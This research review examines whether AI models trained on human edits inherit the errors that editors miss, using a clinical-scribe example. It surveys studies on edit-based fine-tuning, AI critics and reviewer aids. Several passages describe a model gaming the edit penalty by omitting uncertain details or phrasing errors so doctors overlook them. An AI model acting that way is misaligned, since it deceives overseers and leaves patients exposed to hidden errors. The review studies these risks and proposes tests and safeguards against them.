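If doctors correct wrong statements more often than they notice missing ones, an AI scribe could similarly learn to lower its penalty by leaving out details it has low confidence in. The draft note would then omit Mrs. K.'s dose and look cleaner.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model is less able to use such tricks successfully when it trains on real users, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test. They see each attempt as a bug report they can use to improve the training. That is reasonable for a trick that shows up on a chart, as the drop in editing did, but a bug that users overlook may not show up anywhere for months. In one comparison, the newly trained model's changes stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both results could come from better code or from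 faults that take longer to discover.

### What the theory of learning from edits assumes

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* proves that each training method works under certain conditions. One condition, which it calls the balance equation, concerns the direction of people's edits:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user who receives draft y edits it into y′, and π\* is the ideal model. For example, two notes might be identical except that one says 10 mg and the other 40 mg. If the ideal model is 50 times as likely to write the 10 mg version, doctors must be 50 times as likely to change 40 to 10 as to change 10 to 40.

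A low catch rate doesn't violate this condition. Doctors who correct only 5% of the wrong doses meet it if they make 0.1% of the right ones wrong. They would violate it if they habitually changed any unusual dose to the usual one, because many of their edits would then replace a right dose with a wrong one.

The other condition on users is that, whatever the draft, they have some chance, γ, of turning it into the best possible response. Each round of editing then closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the model's drafts and the ideal. With a γ of 0.3, up to 70% of the gap can remain, as in the earlier example, where the model started with 10% of doses wrong and still had 7% wrong afterward. More data doesn't remove this leftover gap from the guarantee for fine-tuning. The guarantee for preference training doesn't depend on the size of γ, which fits the idea that occasional corrections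 can be enough.

But γ is the chance of fixing every error at once. If a draft has ten deep errors and a doctor has an independent 30% chance of catching each, the chance of catching all ten is about six in a million. The guarantee for fine-tuning is then very weak, although fine-tuning may still do better than guaranteed. If an interpreter never passed on Mrs. K.'s allergy, the doctor cannot add it, and the condition fails completely.

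The more basic limit is that the theory defines the ideal model as the one that best combines a low expected edit cost with staying close to the original model. If doctors never notice wrong doses, a note with a wrong dose can be as good as a correct one by this definition. The theorems are about how much users will edit, so they imply accuracy only if users correct errors.

The paper's experiments come closer than most to showing what incomplete corrections do. An AI model played the user and had a hidden list of wishes about style, such as "second person narrative" or "brief". A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak" user chose some of the wishes at random each time and ignored the rest. The researchers trained models on one user's edits and then measured how much the strong user changed their output. These are the results for summaries, with the number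 of changes divided by the length of the draft:

| Training method | Trained on the strong user's edits | Trained on the weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both methods combined | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot when the edits were complete and hardly at all when they weren't. Preference training did better than fine-tuning with incomplete edits, and combining the two methods did best with both kinds of edits. The pattern was much weaker for emails, where fine-tuning scored 0.42 with complete edits and 0.45 with incomplete ones, and preference training scored 0.34 with either. Each experiment had only three runs, and results for fine-tuning on the weak user's summaries varied widely between runs.

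The weak user is a more favorable case than a person who overlooks deep errors. It ignored wishes at random, so it still attended to each wish some of the time, whereas a doctor may miss the same kind of error in every note. All the wishes were also about style. The researchers didn't test training on edit cost because it was difficult to implement.

The tasks came from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), which inferred a user's unstated preferences from edits and also used an AI model as the user. Both papers leave tests with real people for later work.

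### What doctors add

The most detailed evidence about training on clinical edits concerns a different problem, which is that doctors add information the model didn't have. Jeong and colleagues examined the diagnosis and plan section of notes from 30,000 encounters in more than 50 specialties. An AI tagger flagged 57% of the edited notes as containing unsupported changes. One of the researchers reviewed 20 of the flagged notes and confirmed 80% of them. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate that just over 45% of edited notes contained unsupported changes. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 54%, or higher if the tagger missed some.

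Edits like these aren't publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues simulated some for training. They took 5,821 hospital stays from a public database and had three small AI models summarize each stay from the patient's earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had actually written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and judged all of them reasonable.

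Fine-tuning on the edited summaries made all three models agree more with clinicians and stick less closely to the patient's records. On a five-point scale for accuracy against those records, the model Gemma fell from 2.32 to 2.14, Llama from 2.92 to 1.95 and Qwen from 3.39 to 1.94. Jeong and colleagues then undid some or all of the edits that their tagger had marked as unsupported and trained Qwen again:

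| Qwen's training data | Overlap with the clinician's medical terms (0 to 1) | Statements supported by the records | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 90% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.38 | 75% | 1.9 |
| 30% of unsupported edits undone | 0.38 | 78% | 2.2 |
| 50% undone | 0.37 | 81% | 2.4 |
| 75% undone | 0.38 | 83% | 2.7 |
| 100% undone | 0.37 | 88% | 3.3 |

Removing the unsupported edits restored most of the lost groundedness and barely reduced agreement with clinicians. Nurse practitioners who compared summaries of ten hospital stays found a similar pattern. In eight of the ten cases, the untrained model's summary was better supported than that of the model trained on all edits. After filtering, the trained model's summary was at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine.

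The filter depends on an imperfect tagger, which agreed with clinicians on 75% to 80% of the edits compared. When Jeong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the tagger instead of GPT-5.5, filtering still helped but restored less groundedness. Some edits may also have seemed unsupported only because the database lacked the relevant notes.

This is good evidence for one prediction of the evidence view, that a model trained on edits will invent details where the editor used information the model lacks. If Mrs. K.'s doctor adds "no ankle swelling" after an examination nobody described aloud, a model that imitates the note may learn to report ankle findings it has no information about. Here the harm comes from a true statement the doctor added. The wrong dose is the reverse case, where the harm comes from an error the model made and the doctor left in.

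The experiment provides little evidence about missed errors because the simulated editor had a clinician's summary to work from and instructions to fix every conflict. A busy doctor would probably miss much more. But the editor also had instructions to keep specific clinical findings that appeared only in the draft, since clinicians leave out many valid details. An invented finding that was missing from the clinician's summary could therefore stay in the draft and end up in the training data. Filtering wouldn't remove it, because the filter only undoes edits and nobody had edited the finding.

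The filter could restore an error that a doctor had caught. Suppose nobody says the dose aloud at Mrs. K.'s visit, the scribe writes 40 mg, and the doctor corrects it to 10 mg from the prescription. The model never received the prescription, so the filter would treat the correction as unsupported and put 40 mg back in the training note. Deleting the dose from the training note would be safer, since the transcript supports neither number.

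### Edits that improve the prose

Chakrabarty and colleagues' data show what a model can learn from skilled editors who aren't looking for false statements. Eighteen writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs and put each edit into one of seven categories. The most common were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and clichés (17%). The remaining three were purple prose, lack of detail and inconsistent tense. No category covered factual errors, and the writers chose "other" only ten times.

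That is sensible for fiction, which made up 77% of the paragraphs. Some of the others were about real people and places. One prompt asked how the restaurateur Yudai Kanayama had reinvented the Japanese fruit sandwich, and the AI model had to answer without a source. An editor could polish an invented account of the sandwich, and nothing in the task would prompt them to check it. Editors could also add details of their own if they thought a paragraph needed more. That is good editing in a short story, but a model that learns the habit and applies it to food journalism will make things up.

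In a follow-up paper, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 pairs of AI drafts and expert edits to build a reward model, which scores text so that developers can train other models or choose among their outputs. It learned to pick the edited version of a paragraph and to predict the scores that writers had given. On 4,729 judgments of which of two texts was better written, its accuracy averaged 74% across five datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

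The reward model's accuracy averaged 74% but varied widely. It was right 99.8% of the time on one collection that compared AI text with human text, 73% on new pairs from the writers' edits, and only 51% on comparisons by members of the public. A program that only detects AI text averaged 65%, so part of the reward model's accuracy may come from recognizing AI text.

The reward model's scores did reflect what experts like. When the researchers applied the writers' edits to a paragraph one at a time, its median score rose by 0.2 with each edit. Nine other professional writers agreed with the model's choice between two texts 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point.

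None of this tests whether a text is true. If two versions of Mrs. K.'s note differed only in the dose, the reward model would have no basis for choosing the right one. The researchers also used it to pick the best of 20 edited versions of a text, and the writers usually preferred its choice to the first draft. Some of these texts were marketing copy for real products. A version that gave a kettle a feature it doesn't have could be chosen if it read better. The invented feature might even help, since the reward model learned from edits that replaced vague statements with specific ones.

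### Testing whether missed errors carry over

No published experiment appears to have tested the central claim directly. A direct test would mean training models on edits that leave a known number of deep errors in place, then counting the errors the models make. Jeong and colleagues used an editor that had the answers, and the weak user in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* overlooked matters of style.

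A direct test could start with recordings of simulated visits in which someone states every fact that belongs in the note. A model would draft the notes, and clinicians would compare each draft with the transcript and list all its errors. From the same drafts, the researchers would then make four sets of corrected notes:

| Training set | Surface errors corrected | Deep errors corrected | Unsupported additions |
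|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction | All | All | None |
| Random misses | 90% | 30% of every kind | None |
| Systematic misses | 90% | Every error of some kinds and none of the others, for 30% overall | None |
| Additions | All | All | As common as in real notes |

Comparing the first three sets would isolate the effect of missed errors, and comparing the first with the last would isolate the effect Jeong and colleagues found. For each set, the researchers would fine-tune one model on the set itself and train another on preference pairs from it. Clinicians would then check the models' notes for new visits against the transcripts, counting wrong statements separately from omissions. Similarity to signed notes would not be a valid measure, because those notes may contain the same errors.

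If missed errors carry over as the simple calculation suggests, fine-tuning on the set with random misses will remove about 30% of the deep errors, and fine-tuning on the fully corrected set will remove far more. Random misses should harm preference training less. If the misses are systematic, the kinds of error that nobody corrected should stay about as common as before with either method.

The results could be better than that, because modern models already know a lot about medicine and can compare a note with a transcript. A few hundred corrected doses might teach a model that the dose in the note should match the one in the conversation, even if thousands of other notes break that rule. The model might apply the same rule to lab results that no doctor had corrected. If the model trained with random misses were as accurate as the one trained on full corrections, developers would have much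 less reason to worry about incomplete editing.

A model trained to reduce the amount of editing might learn to phrase its errors so that people overlook them. Testing this needs a separate experiment with real editors, because a simulated editor with a fixed chance of catching each kind of error doesn't respond to phrasing. Doctors would edit a model's drafts, researchers would train the model to need less editing, and the doctors would edit the new drafts, for several rounds. Other doctors would then edit a mixture of drafts from the original and final models without knowing which model wrote each draft. Reliably detecting a drop from 30% to 20% in the share of deep errors caught would take about 300 deep errors from each model.

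A lower catch rate alone wouldn't prove that the model had learned to hide its errors. Yamada's students corrected a smaller share of errors in a better translation, possibly because the easy errors were already gone. The researchers would also have to count the deep errors in each model's drafts. If there were fewer deep errors, training might just have removed the obvious ones. If there were at least as many as before, and doctors caught fewer of them, the model would have moved toward Model C.

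The weakest part of the first experiment is that the researchers choose which errors to leave in, and real doctors may miss different ones. Yao and colleagues' data already paired transcripts and AI drafts with the notes as doctors and scribes edited them. A company with similar records could pay clinicians to check a sample of edited notes against the transcripts and correct any errors the first editors missed. It could then train one model on the edited notes and another on the fully corrected ones, and compare the two to see how much the missed errors mattered.

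## Whether checklists, source documents and AI critics raise the catch rate

On the evidence view, the way to help correctors miss fewer errors is to change what they have in front of them, for example by putting the prescription beside Mrs. K.'s note or having an AI system flag doubtful lines. Some of these aids help people catch deep errors, but where the aid is wrong or gives no sign of the error, people often do no better than they would without it, and sometimes do worse.

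### Instructions, checklists and separate passes

Telling people what to look for can help a great deal. It did when Braz and colleagues asked reviewers to look for security problems, but adding a checklist to that instruction brought no further improvement. A checklist may help more with omissions such as Mrs. K.'s allergy, though a general list can't include a remark that nobody predicted. Fox and colleagues propose drawing up a new list from each visit's transcript, which avoids this problem.

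Editors can also read a text once for form and again for facts. There is little direct evidence on whether this catches more deep errors, but some related results support it. Hsu and Kaiser found that a typo seemed to distract readers from an error of meaning in the same sentence, so fixing typos first should remove that distraction. When Braz and colleagues asked reviewers to look again for a security flaw, some found it but nobody found the ordinary bug. People may mostly find the kind of error they are looking for, which is a reason to check facts in a separate reading.

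### The source beside the draft

People with access to the source can catch an error like the wrong dose, but many still miss such errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood hired 124 online workers to compare short AI-written hotel blurbs with the longer descriptions they summarized. Each worker got ten blurbs, including two chosen as attention checks. In one of these, the AI had praised a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, although passing earned them a bonus.

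The workers also raised many false alarms. Experts examined 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 weren't errors. False alarms were more common with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a fact as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. A doctor with a long transcript would have the same difficulty, so it may be better to link each statement to the line that supports it than to supply the whole document.

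In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an AI agent's work by reading a wordy log of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors.

The hotel experiment had no group without the descriptions, so it can't show how much the descriptions helped. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) made a direct comparison for AI checkers. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 492 AI-written functions, 258 of them faulty, with and without a description of the problem each function was meant to solve. With the description, GPT-4o judged 68.5% of the functions correctly and Gemini 63.9%. Without it, both models judged less accurately and broke more working code. Gemini's suggested changes broke 13.5% of the correct functions with the description and nearly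 a quarter without it.

### Highlighting suspect words

Translators normally have the original text beside the draft, yet they still miss errors they could find by comparing the two. Sarti and colleagues tested whether highlighting suspect words would help. In the main part of the study, 24 professionals edited the same machine translations from English, half of them into Italian and half into Dutch. Six translators saw no highlights. Three other groups of six each saw a different kind of highlight: words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed, words that an error-detection system had flagged, or words for which the translation model's uncertainty was high.

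Translators without highlights corrected 44% of the 13 planted errors. Those with highlights corrected between 60% and 63%, depending on the kind. The gain varied a lot by type of error (the last column averages the three kinds of highlight):

| Planted error | Number | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acronym | 4 | 4% | 37% |
| Wrong number, or two numbers swapped | 2 | 42% | 67% |
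| Wrong name, title or term | 4 | 63% | 79% |
| Reversed meaning, such as a missing "not" | 2 | 58% | 58% |
| Added content | 1 | 100% | 78% |

These are deep errors, since a translation with the wrong number can still read well. More than half of the gain came from acronyms, which translators may not have thought to compare letter by letter. Highlights made no difference to how often translators caught reversed meanings, but there were only two of these errors and six translators in each group, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

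Translators seem to have kept checking text that wasn't highlighted. The error-detection system left three of the planted errors unmarked in both languages. Translators who used the system corrected 36% of these errors, compared with 39% for translators who worked without highlights.

But the highlights looked less useful in the rest of the text than on the planted errors. Other professionals marked the remaining errors in a sample of the finished translations. Adding the Italian and Dutch averages gives 43 major errors left by translators without highlights, 38 by those who saw the earlier editors' changes, and about 60 by those with either kind of automatic highlight. Each average covers only three people, so one careless translator could account for much of the difference, but these results give no reason to expect automatic highlights to improve a whole translation.

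Highlighting didn't reliably save time either. Sarti and colleagues found that two-thirds of translators worked more slowly with highlights than without them on biomedical texts, while two-thirds worked faster with them on social media posts. Translators changed only 20% to 37% of the highlighted text, and several complained that the highlights often weren't on real mistakes. Most said that highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results for planted errors suggest that they were wrong about this, so counting the errors correctors catch is a better way to test an aid than asking them whether it works.

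### A second corrector

A second reader is most useful for errors that the first missed by chance. Two independent readers who each find 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones together find 96% of the easy ones but only 19% of the hard ones. Someone with different evidence can add much more, as the transcriptionists who had the recordings did in Zhou and colleagues' study.

Second readers may also find few faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI with ChatGPT answers that one paid annotator had rated "flawless". A second annotator rated only 6% of them substantially lower. The researchers also had an AI critic, a model trained to point out faults, examine a large number of "flawless" answers. In 24% of the cases where the critic identified a problem, an annotator who read the critique agreed that the problem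 substantially lowered the rating.

That comparison overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some annotators may also have accepted criticisms that were wrong or trivial. Still, if a critic flags one doubtful answer in every few, a second reader can use their time far better by checking those answers than by checking answers at random.

### Correcting with an AI critic

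Most of OpenAI's study was about code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and the critic, a version of GPT-4, caught substantially more of them than other contractors did. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. The critic also reported more bugs that didn't exist.

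Contractors who started from the AI critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone. But their reviews were no more complete than the critic's own. The contractors often deleted its comments and less often added their own. In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to choose which of two solutions to a competition problem worked, and the critic's comments did not significantly help them.

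Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, provide better evidence on whether people stop looking for problems in places a critic hasn't flagged. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, but some made it work incorrectly, such as a conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16. They then compared 72 reviews by 29 programmers. Each review started from no earlier review, one by ChatGPT, or one that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete list themselves but told the programmers that an AI system had written it.

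| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of planted problems in the final review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of problems reported, planted or not | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code that the group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the programmers had kept those and found half of the rest themselves, they would have reached 71%. They reached only 50%, which means they found roughly one in seven of the problems ChatGPT had missed. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians, and the problems ChatGPT missed may have been hard for people too. But the programmers concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had mentioned, so its review probably narrowed their search.

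The additional problems they reported were mostly minor, and they saved no time because they had to read and check ChatGPT's comments. The complete review shows that people will accept a good critic's findings, but not that they would notice anything the critic had missed.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 on other tasks also found that people benefit more from AI help when the AI is right:

- In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI system's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the cases it got wrong. Showing them two contrasting AI outputs seemed to prevent this.
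- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people its two likeliest answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance.
- *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is more encouraging. People reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond, caught most of the AI system's mistakes. They gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its errors.

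A critic can therefore be worth using even if it makes people less alert. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers finish their own review before seeing the AI's, so that its comments can't narrow their search. Programmers may not like working in that order. In a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), they generally preferred starting from an AI review to asking for help when they wanted it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

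### What AI checkers miss

If people seldom look beyond a critic's comments, any errors the critic misses are likely to stay. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) made 22 types of change to AI-written answers and asked models to score the answers before and after. GPT-4 Turbo failed to lower its score for 10% of the answers made incoherent, compared with 59% of those given wrong numbers and 59% of those changed to ignore the order the user asked for.

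This resembles the surface view, since incoherence is obvious from the text and a wrong number usually isn't. But GPT-4 Turbo also didn't lower its score for 80% of the answers with spelling errors. It may have detected some of these errors and treated them as too minor to penalize, although its explanations for the scores mentioned only a few of the errors it hadn't penalized.

Detailed scoring criteria made the model miss more factual errors, 73% compared with 54% without them. The criteria came with a three-point scale, which left little room for small deductions, and a five-point scale helped slightly. Giving the model a correct answer for comparison helped far more. It then gave a perfect score to only 11% of the answers with factual errors, but it also marked down 37% of the answers whose changes were harmless.

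Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared errors marked by AI models with those marked by online workers who had passed a qualifying test. They judged 49.5% of a sample of the models' marks to be correct, and 45.3% of the workers'. The models' sample also included a harder task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. These percentages measure false alarms, so either group could have missed most of the errors. Marking errors in the text also works poorly for omissions. OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60 per thousand texts and took 22 seconds per text, while the workers cost about $500 per thousand and took 129 seconds per text.

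The models' correct marks often fell in different places from the workers', which suggests that an AI checker could be a useful second reader. But a model probably can't usefully check its own writing. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI system found no faults in its own critique of a scientific paper, while a human reviewer who consulted that paper worried that the critique might be biased.

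Newer models do much better on some tasks, such as finding bugs in chip designs, but GPT-5.4 missed most of the wrong words planted in Nikkei articles when it had no source. Even a stronger model would need the prescription to determine that Mrs. K. takes 10 mg.

### Measuring one's own correctors

Specific instructions and highlights have the best evidence for helping human correctors catch deep errors, though neither works for every type. An AI critic helps with the errors it finds itself, but ChatGPT's reviews mainly added minor errors to those caught. Catch rates vary so much between groups and tasks that an organization that wants to train a model on edits should measure its own correctors' catch rates.

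One way to measure the catch rate is to mix drafts containing planted errors into reviewers' normal work. In a clinic, these should be copies that never enter a patient's record. The planted errors should cover every type that matters. For example, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, planted both faults and "code smells", or signs of poor design. Some drafts should contain no errors, to measure how often reviewers correct or doubt sound text. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, counts these cases separately from those in which people accept a faulty draft.

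The planted errors should be about as hard to find as real ones. OpenAI's contractors made their bugs harder to find than the ones people had already caught in ChatGPT's code, partly by checking that an AI critic sometimes missed them. A clinic could reuse real errors found after a doctor had signed the note, which are at least the kind its doctors miss.

Suppose the clinic plants 40 errors of each of three types. Its doctors also edit 1,000 real notes, each of which gives one dose. Dividing their corrections by their catch rate gives the estimated totals:

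| | Planted errors caught | Real errors corrected | Estimated real errors | Estimated errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 36 of 40 (90%) | 450 | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong doses | 12 of 40 (30%) | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Missing allergies | 8 of 40 (20%) | 10 | 50 | 40 |

Typos make up 92% of the corrections but less than a third of the remaining errors. These estimates are rough, because catching 12 of 40 is compatible with a true catch rate from 18% to 45%. There could have been between 67 and 167 wrong doses.

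False alarms can distort the estimate further. If doctors change 1% of the correct doses in the error-free drafts, about nine of the 30 dose changes in the real notes probably replaced a correct dose with a wrong one. That leaves 21 genuine corrections and lowers the estimate from 100 wrong doses to about 70.

The clinic can weight each correction by one divided by the catch rate for that kind of error, so that a corrected typo counts as 1.1, a corrected dose as 3.3 and an added allergy as 5. This would also remove Model C's advantage under a penalty for edits, as long as the clinic knew the catch rate for each model. Correctors caught 20% of Model C's deep errors and 30% of Model A's, so the weighted penalties for deep errors would average 12 for Model C and 10 for Model A, which are the numbers of deep errors they actually made. To find each model's catch rate, experts would have to check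 a sample of its edited notes against the recordings, because planting the same errors in both models' drafts wouldn't show that Model C's own errors are harder to spot.

Weighting the corrections doesn't fix the errors that nobody corrected. Of the 970 notes in which doctors left the dose alone, about 70 would still have the wrong dose, and a model that imitates signed notes would learn from those 70 too. Someone with the prescriptions could check all 970 in under three hours, at ten seconds each. Finding the missing allergies would take much longer, because someone would have to search the transcript of every visit.
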